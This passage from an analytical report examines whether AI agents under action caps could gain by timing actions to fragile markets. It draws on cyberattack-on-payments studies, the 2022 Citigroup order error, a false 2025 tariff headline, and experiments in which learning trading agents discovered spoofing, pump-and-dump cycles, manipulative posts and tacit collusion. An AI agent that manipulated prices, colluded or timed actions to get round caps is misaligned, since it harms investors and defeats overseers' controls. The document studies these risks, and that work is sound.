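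The length of an outage matters much more than the day it starts. If the bank stayed down for five days in March instead of one, the other banks' total shortfall would grow from about $160 billion to almost $1.5 trillion. Averaged over 2020, it would grow from $120 billion to $1.1 trillion. By this measure, striking in March rather than on an average day increases the damage by a little over a third, while keeping the bank down for five days multiplies it by about nine. The increase is more than fivefold because a bank's cushion absorbs only its early losses. The invented bank's cushion absorbs $1 billion of the $1.5 billion it loses on the first day, but none of what it loses later, so its shortfall after five days is $6.5 billion, thirteen times the first day's. Limiting the size or duration of a disruption would therefore greatly reduce the damage here, even if the attacker timed it perfectly.

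### Why the date of an attack isn't random

For cyber attacks, Eisenbach and colleagues reject banks' usual assumption that computer failures happen regardless of the state of the markets, because the attacker chooses the target and the date. An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible has a reason to strike during a panic. So does a criminal who demands a ransom, since a bank under stress may be more likely to pay and may pay more. Attacks and market stress can also share a cause. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, markets fell and the threat of cyber attacks rose.

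The distinction between random and chosen timing matters even when panics are rare. Suppose that one day in a hundred is a panic and that an attack then does 50 per cent more damage than on a calm day. An attack on a random day does only half a per cent more damage on average than one on a calm day, so a bank that assumes random timing can almost ignore panics. An attacker who waits for a panic does 50 per cent more damage. Eisenbach and colleagues don't show that attackers wait for panics. Their article estimates the damage from a successful attack but doesn't estimate how likely one is.

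*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), an earlier study of payments in 2018, estimated how much an attacker could gain from knowing more. It compared attacks on an average day with attacks by three increasingly well-informed attackers. The first knew only the dates on which payments regularly peak, and attacking on those dates raised the impact by about 11 per cent. The second had spent time inside the target bank's systems and knew when it would make unusually large payments, which raised the impact by about 25 per cent. The third attacked each bank on the day of the year when an attack would do the most damage, which raised the impact by about 63 per cent. A real attacker could not count on finding that day, because doing so would also require knowing other banks' payments and reserves.

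The 63 per cent figure comes from 2018, a year without a panic on the scale of March 2020. It isn't strictly comparable with the March 2020 result, because the two studies measure impact slightly differently and the 2018 figure uses each bank's own worst day. But together they suggest that a very well-informed attacker could do about as much damage by exploiting ordinary fluctuations as a less informed one could by exploiting a panic.

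Public signs of stress are also an imperfect guide. In the monthly data since 1997, the VIX and the level of reserves together explain only about 16 per cent of the variation in payments within a year. Even in March 2020, when the signs were unusually clear, the panic peaked after the network was most fragile. Danielsson gives 16 March as the date on which an attack would have made the crisis worse, but by then the share of the network at risk had been falling for nearly two weeks. An attacker following a threshold rule set to trigger only at the height of the panic would have missed the peak in that share.

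### The Federal Reserve also chose its moment

The share fell at about the time the Federal Reserve began supplying banks with much more money. From the start of March, it made more short-term loans against securities, and it expanded this lending on 9 and 16 March. It also bought assets on a large scale, which added to banks' reserves. The steep fall in vulnerability began in the second week of March. By April, the top five banks' daily payments were only about twice their reserves, so a missing payment mattered much less.

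Eisenbach and colleagues infer the effect of these measures from their timing. The payment-weighted share of the network at risk fell early, while the number of banks at risk kept rising until 30 March, as one would expect if the first loans mainly helped the largest banks. An attacker interested in small banks would therefore have had several more weeks to act.

The Federal Reserve was trying to calm markets, and the protection against cyber attacks was a side effect. Even so, its intervention raises a serious objection to the argument that an agent can defeat an action cap by waiting for fragile moments. Defenders can see many of the same signs of stress as an attacker, and a central bank can respond with sums that no capped agent could match. If they respond quickly, small actions have less effect just when the agent would like to take them. An agent that expects this has to act before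 the system is at its most fragile, and so gains less from waiting.

Banks have defences of their own. In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2023) studied a real, several-day attack on a company that provided payment technology to a number of American banks. The company took its systems offline, and on the first day its customers sent 46 per cent less by value over Fedwire than other banks did. Some banks expecting this money had to draw on their reserves or borrow, in some cases from the Federal Reserve. But the attack disrupted only 0.32 per cent of all Fedwire payments that day, and would have disrupted 0.7 per cent if the customers hadn't switched to slower, more manual ways of paying. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening, which helped banks that were short of money catch up and kept the trouble from spreading further.

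Kotidis and Schreft use this case to criticise studies of hypothetical attacks, which leave out backup plans and whose results depend on assumptions about how banks react. The criticism applies to the scenario for March 2020, in which the stopped bank sends nothing all day. But the real attack was also milder because the very largest banks usually send their payments to Fedwire directly and so weren't cut off. Kotidis and Schreft keep the date of the attack secret, so we also can't tell from it whether backup plans work as well in a panic.

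Danielsson gives reasons to expect that they would work less well. During a crisis, the officials and bank executives who would handle an attack are already in emergency meetings about something else. A missing payment looks like a sign that the sender is insolvent, whereas on a calm day people would blame its computers. Central banks supply emergency money through the payment system, so an attack that disables it may also block that money. The Federal Reserve succeeded in March 2020 without facing an attack of this kind.

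Defenders also need time to act. The vulnerability rose from mid-February and peaked on 3 March, which gave a prepared attacker perhaps two weeks. A central bank may never notice a period of fragility that lasts only an hour or affects a single small market.

### Are the gains large enough?

The estimates for the payment system are much smaller than the gains in the earlier worked example, where an agent chose the best of 10,000 moments.

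| Comparison | Gain from timing |
|---|---|
| Dates known from the calendar, 2018 | 1.11 |
| Days of large payments by the target bank, 2018 | 1.25 |
| Total shortfall after one day, March against the 2020 average | about 1.4 |
| Share of the network impaired, peak against the 2020 average | about 1.5 |
| Each bank's worst day in hindsight, 2018 | 1.63 |
| Forgone payments with hoarding, March against the rest of 2020 | nearly 3 |
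| Worked example, exponential leverage, best 100 moments | 5.6 |
| Worked example, Pareto leverage, best 100 moments | 18 |
| Worked example, Pareto leverage, best 10 moments | 64 |

A regulator could offset gains like those in the first six rows with a somewhat tighter cap. Cutting an agent's budget by a third cancels a 1.5-fold gain from timing, and cutting it by two-thirds cancels a threefold gain. This doesn't work for the Pareto agent, whose gain from timing grows as its budget shrinks. The argument about small actions depends on gains closer to those at the bottom of the table.

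The measured gains are low partly because the share of a network can't exceed 100 per cent. The average was 40 per cent, so no day could have been more than 2.5 times as bad as that. The dollar figures have no such limit, and one of them is the highest of the six.

The disruption is also very large. A top-five bank handles, on average, about a tenth of all Fedwire payments, or some $300 billion a day, and stopping it does great damage at any time. The gain from timing could be far higher for a small action that usually has no effect. The estimates for March 2020 don't show whether this is true, because no version of the scenario involves an action that a cap would plausibly permit.

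The closest test is in the earlier study, where Eisenbach and colleagues asked how many small American banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, an attacker would have to stop to push one of the top five banks below its threshold. On 227 of the 250 business days in 2018, stopping all of them would not have been enough. On the other 23 days, the median number needed was five, and on at least a quarter of those days one was enough. When the researchers included US branches of foreign banks, which are often small but make large payments, an attacker could have succeeded on 180 days.

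The argument needs an act that achieves nothing on most days to succeed on a few, and this one does, but partly because of how impairment is defined. On some of those few days the large bank was presumably already near its threshold, so a small loss was enough to push it across. It would have been only slightly worse off than the day before and might not have noticed. Such a threshold can make a small action look very powerful when it has little real effect. The result would mean more if crossing the threshold set off something else, such as hoarding by the large bank, but this test assumes that the other banks go on paying as usual.

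The cash-machine example implies a much larger gain, because a failure that would be a nuisance on one day might have helped to cause a crisis on another. Danielsson counts the lost output from such a crisis, which he puts in the trillions, as part of the cost of the attack that set it off. That overstates the attack's contribution if the crisis would have happened anyway, and Danielsson and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a system close to collapse has many potential triggers. If there was an 80 per cent chance that something else would have set off the same crisis a few days later, the cash-machine failure added only about a fifth of the expected loss. A fifth of the loss from a financial crisis is still much greater than the loss from a few days without cash machines, so the gain from timing would be far above three. But this rests on a judgement about what could have happened on one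 day in 2008, and nobody has estimated how likely it was.

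## Two market shocks: a mistaken order on a holiday and a false headline in a sell-off

A stock market can become fragile and recover within minutes, too quickly for a central bank to respond. The *price impact* of a trade is the change in price that a trade of its size causes, and it depends on the orders already waiting. Exchanges keep these orders in an *order book*, which *Order book dynamics with liquidity fluctuations* (2020) describes as an electronic list of the prices and sizes at which people are offering to buy and sell. The *depth* of the book is the number of shares on offer close to the current price.

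The order book shows why selling 1,000 shares, as in the earlier example, can lower the price by one cent in a busy market and by fifty cents in a thin one. If the best offers from buyers in the busy market are for 600 shares at $10.00 and 900 at $9.99, the sale uses up the first offer and part of the second. In the thin market, the best offers might be for 200 shares at $10.00, 300 at $9.80 and 700 at $9.50, and the sale uses up the first two and part of the third. The seller receives an average of only $9.69 a share, and so bears part of the cost of lowering the price. A sale of 100 shares wouldn't move the price in either market.

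When the order book is nearly empty, even a very small order can move the price sharply. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites an estimate that disappearing orders may have contributed to 38 per cent of mini-flash crashes (brief, sudden price moves) between 2006 and 2011.

Depth changes with the hour because traders post fewer orders when few others are there to trade with, as in the early morning. It also falls when a large financial centre has a public holiday, because its traders stay at home while exchanges in other countries stay open.

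Fear also reduces depth. Anyone who offers to buy a share at $10.00 runs the risk that bad news will cut its value to $9.50 and that someone will accept the offer before the buyer can cancel it. This risk grows when prices swing sharply, so traders withdraw their offers or move them further from the current price. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, found that the fastest traders used up other people's offers during crashes, even when the exchange was rewarding them for supplying their own. Slower traders bought at the reduced price.

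An agent can see much of a market's depth on a screen, so depth is easier to observe than most other sources of leverage. But the displayed offers may disappear before the agent acts.

### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

On Monday 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their dollar value, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of two British regulators that later fined the firm. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

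A data feed was also down, and the order system used −1 in place of the index price. The one figure the trader checked was therefore −58 million, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

| Stage | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended sale | | $58 million |
| Order as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by fixed limits on each stock | 58 | $248 billion |
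| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

The limits that blocked the $248 billion applied to any stock for which the order exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. For the other stocks, the system only issued warnings. It put 711 messages in one pop-up window that showed 18 at a time. Without scrolling down, the trader overrode all the messages that could be overridden. An algorithm then divided the remaining orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. Selling began at 08:56:40. During the selling, the firm's systems suspended 242 of the orders, apparently in most cases because of a cap on the rate of messages. At 09:07 the trader looked at the desk's risk figures and saw that something was wrong.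 The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts.

By then the firm had sold about 24 times as much as the trader intended, though only 0.3 per cent of what the trader had entered. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 per cent below its previous close. Stockholm's main index fell by 8 per cent at one point, according to Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading* (2022). Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* puts the temporary fall in the value of European shares at €300 billion, or $315 billion. That is about $225 for every dollar of shares that Citigroup sold.

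This ratio probably exaggerates the effect of the order. The FCA says only that the sales coincided with the fall. Cyprus Mail reports that the STOXX 600, a broader European index, was already down before it lost roughly another two percentage points in about two minutes. One fund director told Bloomberg that the real problem was the algorithms and stop orders (instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level) that the mistake had triggered.

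The market also seems to have absorbed the later sales much better than the first ones, because the fall lasted only a few minutes, yet Citigroup's sales were still mounting rapidly when the trader looked at the risk figures at 09:07. The suspensions may have slowed the selling, and buyers had had time to notice that shares were cheap. The effect of a given amount of Citigroup's selling on prices therefore seems to have fallen a great deal in less than a quarter of an hour.

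### What the regulators said about the limits

The main fault both regulators found was that the London desk had no fixed limit on the total value of an order covering many stocks. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the whole order. The firm already blocked orders that bypassed its algorithms if they were larger than 95 per cent of a stock's average daily trading, and applying that rule to this order would also have cancelled all of it.

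The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that traders could easily click through the warnings, and that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time without checking how an order passed between them. The PRA fined the firm £33.9 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million.

One of the limits did take account of the market, by suspending sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in March 2020, because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and didn't review it again until after the crash. The limit suspended only eight orders at 15 per cent, and the FCA says it would have suspended more at 5 per cent. Keeping it at 5 per cent would presumably have interrupted a lot of legitimate trading in March 2020, but raising it weakened the firm's protection against price impact while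 the market was under stress.

After the crash, Citigroup limited each order from the London desk to $4 billion in total and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. These limits are better suited to catching a typing error than to stopping a well-timed order, because the $4 billion limit is nearly three times what Citigroup sold during the crash. That sale averaged about $5 million for each of 283 stocks, far below the new limit for a single stock. To repeat it deliberately, an agent would have to sell in minutes what the algorithm would normally spread over a day. The cap on the rate of messages might stop it, as might the limit on price moves, which Citigroup has restored to 5 per cent. The FCA says that a limit on the total value of an order reduces only "some of the risk" of deliberate abuse.

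### How much the holiday added

Both regulators mention the holiday, but neither attributes any of the fall to it. Bloomberg reported that the holiday left European markets with about a quarter less liquidity (capacity to absorb trades) than normal. If price impact is inversely proportional to liquidity, the sale had a third more impact than it would have had on an ordinary day, so a fall of 4 per cent would otherwise have been 3 per cent. Under a common rule of thumb, impact grows more slowly, with the square root of the order's size relative to the market's usual volume. The holiday would then have added about 15 per cent to the sale's impact, and the fall on an ordinary day would have been about 3.5 per cent.

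The holiday therefore explains perhaps 0.5 to 1 percentage point of the fall, and even that assumes the order caused the whole 4 per cent. The order would have caused serious trouble on any day, though the head of trading at one asset manager told Bloomberg that this was "the worst day possible for this to happen". On these figures, the timing multiplied the order's effect by 1.15 to 1.33, about as much as Eisenbach and colleagues estimated for attackers who knew when American banks made their largest payments. Cutting the permitted order size by a quarter would cancel that gain.

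The date may have mattered more because of who was at work. The team that normally watched the desk's automated orders was on leave and had handed over to colleagues whose main job was to monitor clients' orders. Those colleagues received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none on. While the market was falling, they telephoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The FCA doesn't connect the first team's leave with the holiday, and it notes that one post on that team had been vacant for a year.

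Outsiders were no better informed. Fortune (2022) relayed a Reuters report that the cause was a miscalculated Nasdaq index of Swedish companies. An agent that wanted a harmful order to run for fourteen minutes instead of two might learn more about when to place it from the staff schedule than from the order book.

### The false headline of 7 April 2025

A headline can move prices even if the person who writes it makes no trades. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on imports from almost every country. Over the next two days the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 10 per cent. On Monday 7 April it opened lower again and fell as much as 4.7 per cent below Friday's close. Investors badly wanted to know whether Trump would delay the tariffs.

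That morning, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett said the president would decide. At about 10:11 in New York, a little-known X account called Hammer Capital posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China.

At about 10:13, the same claim appeared on Walter Bloomberg, an account that had hundreds of thousands of followers but no connection with Bloomberg News. Within a few minutes, the business channel CNBC had read the claim out and shown it in a banner, and Reuters had published a headline based on CNBC's report. By about 10:18, the S&P 500 was 3.4 per cent above Friday's close.

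CNBC soon reported that White House officials knew of no such plan, and by about 10:35 the White House had called the story fake news. The index quickly lost its gains and ended the day down 0.2 per cent. CNBC acknowledged that it had broadcast unconfirmed information while trying to explain the market's moves, and Reuters withdrew its report.

The index rose 8.5 per cent from its lowest to its highest point that morning. That is an upper limit on the effect of the headline, because prices may have begun to recover before the first post. The effect also depended on people repeating the claim. Hammer Capital had few followers, but each outlet that picked up the story gave it a larger audience and made it look more reliable. Rising prices probably helped too, because journalists and traders could take them as a sign that somebody knew something. Under a cap on the number of posts, all this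 would have counted as a single post by Hammer Capital.

Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries other than China, and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5 per cent. So investors were right that a pause would be worth a great deal. The false headline moved prices so much mainly because it seemed to settle a question on which several per cent of the market's value depended. Thin order books probably added to its effect, but we can't tell how much from the day's prices alone.

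The same words would not have had this effect a year earlier, when there was no such tariff to pause. A headline's meaning depends on what people are waiting to hear, so it is hard to change only its timing, as one could with a sale of shares. This doesn't help a regulator who relies on an action cap, because an agent allowed one post a day can choose what to say as well as when.

### A false tweet in a calmer market

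At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.9 per cent in roughly two minutes, briefly taking about $136 billion off the value of its companies. The index recovered within a few more minutes, as the news agency and the White House denied the story.

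The swing in April 2025 was up to nine times as large, in a much more nervous market. The VIX, the index of expected volatility, was around 14 on the day of the false Associated Press tweet and briefly reached 60 on 7 April 2025. But the two messages differed in other ways too. Reporters at the White House could see that there had been no explosion, whereas only Trump and his staff could say whether he was considering a pause. The tariffs also affected company profits more directly. But the Associated Press was a far more credible source than Hammer Capital, which should have made its tweet move the market more. With so many differences among only three cases, we can't tell how much of the larger swing was due to fear.

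No AI system chose the timing of any of these events, either. The Citigroup trader mistyped an order, and Hammer Capital's claim was most likely a garbled account of Hassett's interview. The hackers presumably posted when they had control of the account, although their story may have been easier to believe because two bombs had exploded at the Boston Marathon eight days earlier. Algorithms carried out many of the trades that followed, but that is different from waiting for a fragile moment to act.

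### Trades that a rebound doesn't undo

All three moves largely reversed, which makes it harder for traders to profit from price moves they cause themselves. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about 3.4 per cent of the value of the shares it sold, which is roughly what one would expect if it sold them cheaply and bought them back after the rebound. It had lost money in a similar way in 2018. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of its desks meant to buy and sell the same shares at the closing price, but the exchange rejected both orders for being too large. Citigroup resubmitted part of the purchase without the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price of the shares, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

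An agent that moves a price by trading needs another position that gains from the move to make a profit. In the thin market described earlier, an agent that sold 1,000 shares at an average of $9.69 and bought them back at $10.00 would lose $310. But if it also held a contract that paid the fall in price on 10,000 shares, measured just after the sale, it would receive $5,000. The price would have to stay down only long enough to settle the contract. This would be illegal market manipulation. Trading programs have learned to manipulate prices in simulated markets.

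Someone who spreads a false headline doesn't have to pay to move the price. A trader who put $1 million into an index fund just before the tariff story and sold it 3 per cent higher would have made $30,000 in a few minutes. A trader who knew the story was false could also have profited from the reversal by betting at the peak that prices would fall. There is no public evidence that anyone behind the tariff story made such trades.

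The rebound also came too late for people who had already sold. Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges handled about €378 million of trades in eight minutes during the Citigroup crash, roughly five times the usual volume, and a spokesman told Bloomberg that the exchange saw no reason to cancel any of them. Investors whose stop orders sold near the bottom therefore kept their losses, which were mostly gains for the investors who bought the shares. The €300 billion fall in market value is a poor measure of the harm, because most shareholders didn't trade in those minutes and got the value back.

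A brief fall can do more lasting damage if it forces people to sell. An investor who has borrowed money to buy shares may have to sell when the price drops, even if it recovers an hour later. If enough investors have to do this, their sales push the price down further and force others to sell. Exchanges try to interrupt such spirals by halting trading after large price moves. The three shocks ended before any spiral took hold, and a longer delay in denying the tariff story would mostly have prolonged a rise. An agent that wanted to cause lasting harm would need the fall to happen when many investors had borrowed heavily, and their debts are much harder to see than the order book.

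## Trading agents that learned to move prices

No AI system timed those three shocks, but several trading programs have learned to move prices in simulated markets. Researchers trained them with no instruction except to earn as much as possible. Most used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for each and comes to favour those with higher rewards. Such an experiment can show whether a program finds a profitable manipulation by itself. It can also show whether the program waits for a thin market, but only if the program can choose when to act and the market's depth varies, and few experiments meet both conditions.

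An early example is spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), Byrd found that a capable enough learning agent could arrive at spoofing as its most profitable policy if other traders in the simulation watched the order book. He recounts this result in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025).

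*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes two other forerunners. In 2020, Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which breeds successive generations of strategies, and found a *pump and dump*, in which a trader buys to push a price up and then sells to the traders who follow the rise. In 2016, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues gave a program a list of honest and manipulative actions and let it learn when each one was profitable under different trading costs, penalties and levels of liquidity. Their study comes close to testing whether manipulation depends on the state of the market, but the program didn't have to discover manipulation because it was already on the list.

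### Buying in small pieces and selling at once

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained their own agent to trade a single asset over 21 steps. It had to start and finish with none of the asset, so it could profit only from price moves in between. It could buy or sell up to 15 units at each step and saw only the step number, its holdings and the price.

Write v for the number of units traded at a step, with purchases positive and sales negative. The price then changes according to

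new price = old price + θ × sign(v) × |v|^δ + noise,

while the agent itself trades at

old price + κv.

The θ term is the permanent price impact, which carries over to later steps. The κ term is a temporary cost, which makes large trades more expensive for the agent but does not affect later prices. The researchers set θ at 0.0001, κ at 0.0003 and δ at 0.1.

The low value of δ makes manipulation possible. One trade of 20 units moves the price only about 1.35 times as far as a one-unit trade (20 to the power of 0.1), whereas 20 one-unit trades move it 20 times as far. A trader can therefore push the price up in small steps and then sell everything at once, which hardly pushes it back down. As δ rises towards 1, where impact is proportional to size, the position used in the best strategy of this kind shrinks.

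In this market, a trade one-tenth as large has about eight times as much impact per unit, which weakens a cap on trade size. According to the paper's formula, the best plan that uses only two trade sizes is to buy about 0.18 units in each of the first 18 steps and sell about 1.1 in each of the last three. A regulator could cut the limit from 15 units to 1.1 without affecting this plan. Even a limit of 0.07 units, a cut of more than 99 per cent, would leave about a seventh of the expected profit, because the agent could buy in still smaller pieces.

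Real markets can't follow this formula for very small trades. In the order-book example, a sale of 100 shares didn't move the price, because the best offer to buy was for more shares than that. An exponent of 0.1 is also far below the 0.5 used in the square-root rule of thumb. Tsaknaki and colleagues also assume that the impact is permanent.

After 500 practice runs, their agent bought at each of the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last. They tested it in 1,000 further runs at each of three levels of volatility. They compared it with the two-size plan, which uses the true formula. They also fitted the formula to 500 or 5,000 simulated orders and traded on the estimates.

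| Average profit per round trip | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 |
| Two-size plan, true formula | 0.0013 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |
| Formula fitted to 5,000 orders | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | −0.4082 |
| Formula fitted to 500 orders | −0.1071 | −0.2562 | −0.5942 |

At the two lower volatilities, the agent's profit was small but unlikely to be luck. The formula fitted to 500 orders lost money throughout, presumably because estimation errors made its trades far too large. So the agent did better without a theory of the market than a trader with the right theory and the same amount of data.

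The paper calls the highest volatility realistic because it comes from Microsoft's shares in April 2018. At that level, chance could explain the profits of both the agent and the two-size plan. The manipulation is still profitable on average, since expected profit in the formula doesn't depend on volatility, but the noise hides the profit. The profit on one round trip had a standard deviation of about 0.043, more than 80 times the expected profit of 0.0005. A trader would need roughly 30,000 round trips to be reasonably sure that the method made money. A program learning by trial and error in a real market would face the same noise and would lose money on its errors.

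It is also unclear how much the agent discovered. Its reward at each step was the price times the number of units it bought, minus the trading cost, which encouraged buying at every step. When the researchers reversed the sign of the price-times-units term, which brings the reward closer to the cash the agent pays and receives, it sold first. Both directions are equally profitable in this market. Because the agent had to end with no units, steady buying forced it to sell at the end, producing a pump and dump whether or not it had learned anything about selling at a higher price.

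The agent did have to learn how little to buy, and it learned that well. By the paper's formula, buying evenly over 20 steps and selling once can earn at most about 0.0005, which is what the agent made at the two lower volatilities. Buying twice the best amount would have lost money on average.

The agent could choose at which steps to trade, but θ, κ and δ never changed, so it could not wait for the market to become thin. Instead, it profited from a state it had created, like the adversary that lured game-playing programs into a chosen position. Unlike that adversary, it could make its early actions very small.

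### A trader that repeats the cycle

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) gave a learning agent much more time. They put one large institution in a market with 20,000 small traders, who were more likely to buy if the price had risen over the past five days. The institution was a small neural network. An evolutionary search repeatedly altered the network and kept the versions with the highest return after 2,000 trading days.

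Each day the institution chose what fraction of its maximum order to buy and what fraction to sell. The maximum was about 3 million shares, and the institution's holdings peaked at nearly 15 per cent of the shares available. It could also buy and sell at the same time (wash trading), which the model assumes pushes the price up. The price moved with the square root of net demand, so four times the demand moved it twice as far. It also tended to drift back to a fixed value.

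The institution made money in all 20 test runs, with an average return of 37.7 per cent over 2,000 trading days (about eight years), or only around 4 per cent a year. The institution typically went through nine cycles of about 222 days each. In a cycle, it bought heavily for 26 days, wash traded for 38, sold gradually for 130 and then let the price return to normal for 28. Simple rules, such as buying after a rise or after a fall, didn't produce these cycles. When Zhou and colleagues removed the effect of wash trading on the price, the average return rose slightly, to 39.7 per cent, so the profit didn't depend on that effect.

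In a simplified mathematical version of the market, regular cycles begin only when the institution's capital passes a threshold. That threshold is about a nineteenth of the capital used in the main version, so a strict limit on capital would prevent the cycles, but it wouldn't prevent the profit. Institutions trained with slightly less capital than the threshold still found profitable strategies, because a trader can gain from a single temporary rise in price without keeping a cycle going.

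The paper's main theoretical claim, that the cycles require square-root impact, needs more support. The abstract says impact proportional to demand makes a market of small traders stable under all conditions, but the main text says it makes such a market unstable when herding is moderate. The simulations all use square-root impact, so their results don't depend on which statement is right.

The institution could choose which days to trade, but normal trading volume was constant, so it couldn't wait for a holiday or a panic. The good moments to sell came after its own buying. In the mathematical version, removing the small traders barely changed the size of the cycles, so the cycles weren't a response to the small traders' mood either.

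### An agent that writes posts

Byrd's 2025 experiment used a more realistic market. He replayed every order from five days of trading in eight American companies and one index fund, so the depth of the order book varied as it had on Nasdaq. The learning agent acted about every 30 seconds. It could order up to 2,000 shares at a time, but could never own more than 1,000 or owe more than 1,000 from short selling. Its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value since its last action.

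The agent also picked a number between −1 and 1, but was not told what the number did. A small language model turned it into a social media post, with a tone ranging from extremely negative at −1 to extremely positive at 1. Once a minute, a second trader read a sample of recent posts and bought if they were mostly positive or sold if they were mostly negative.

As a baseline, Byrd ran both traders in the same market without the agent's posts. With the posts, the agent's average daily profit rose for seven of the nine securities, and by about 50 per cent overall, from $533 to $803. He concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to influence prices in its favour.

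The evidence for this is weaker than the 50 per cent figure makes it seem. Profits varied by thousands of dollars from run to run, and Byrd reports no test of whether the difference could be chance. If all 180 runs in each condition were independent, the spreads he reports would make the difference about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in six. The runs with and without posts used the same days, so comparing them day by day might give a clearer answer.

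The source of the extra money is also unclear. The trader who read the posts lost only about $2.50 a day more than before, while the agent gained $270. The agent may have used the reader's trades to move the price and then profited at the expense of the replayed orders. Those orders came from a fixed recording, so the people behind them couldn't respond to a price that had moved for no good reason.

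This is the only recent experiment in which the agent could choose when to act and market depth varied realistically. However, Byrd measured the agent's profits on the same hour of trading it had already practised on five times. In an earlier test without the second trader, the agent averaged more than $500 in the hour it had practised on and about $20 in a later half-hour. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from knowing what would happen next, similar to the hindsight assumed in the "best" columns of the worked example.

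The agent published a post after every action, so it had no reason to save its posts. To measure the gain from timing, an experimenter would have to limit the number of posts or orders, test the agent on days it had never seen, and compare its chosen moments with random ones. The design still points to a gap in a cap on trading, because the limit of 1,000 shares applied to the agent's holdings but not to its posts.

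### Traders that learned to hold back

Learning agents can also distort prices by trading less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) simulated a market in which several speculators privately learn something about an asset's value. A market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of their orders and those of *noise traders*, who trade for unrelated reasons. If the speculators buy aggressively on good news, their orders reveal it and the price rises before they can gain much. They would each earn more if they all bought less, but each has an incentive to buy more than the others.

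The speculators used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the expected payoff of each action in each state, so they chose from a fixed list of order sizes. Their reward was trading profit, and their only memory of the market was the previous period's price. The benchmarks were the profits of speculators who compete fully and of speculators who act as a perfect cartel. The Q-learning traders earned more than fully competing speculators would, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

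They did this in two ways, depending on the amount of noise trading. When there was little noise, the speculators could tell from an unusual price that one of them had traded too much. The others then traded more aggressively, which cut that speculator's profits, so they all learned to stay within the limit. When there was a lot of noise, they couldn't have detected anyone who exceeded it. But aggressive trades sometimes lost money by bad luck, and the speculators abandoned them too soon. Since they all used the same flawed learning method, they all became too cautious, and all profited. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that collusion disappeared at intermediate levels of noise.

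A cap on order size wouldn't stop this behaviour, because the traders gain by making their orders smaller. It might even help them by preventing any one trader from placing much larger orders than the rest. But when there is little noise, the threat of a burst of aggressive trading is what deters them from doing so, and a tight enough cap would weaken that threat. Which effect is larger would depend on how the cap compares with the size of the orders used as punishment.

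Goldstein also describes a follow-up study by the same three economists, in which the learners' behavior was closer to a pump and dump. The economists gave the learners some ability to plan ahead and added traders who follow price movements. When the asset's underlying value rose, the learners bought enough to push the price well above it, then sold gradually as the price came back down. They again coordinated without communicating. Goldstein shows the path of prices and orders but gives no figures for the profits or the size of the overshoot.

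In the collusion study, the speculators traded in every period at a fixed level of noise, so the study didn't test whether they would wait for a better moment. The follow-up comes closer, because its learners exploited a real rise in value that they hadn't caused and made it larger. But it doesn't show that they passed up weaker opportunities or traded more when the market was thin.

### The official warnings

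Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that trading programs could amplify a shock. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) imagined two such programs based on deep neural networks. The first, Val, estimates what assets are worth. He feared that programs like Val would all react alike, making markets efficient in good times and brittle when something unexpected happened. The second, Flo, predicts what other traders are about to do, such as when a fund will have to sell.

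A sudden change in supply or demand would be bad for Val but could be very profitable for Flo. Hall asked why a program that profits from such changes wouldn't make them larger or more frequent. In the extreme case, it might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and amplify any shock. He added that this incentive could stay hidden on a normal day. Such a program would resemble the patient holder in Axelrod's model.

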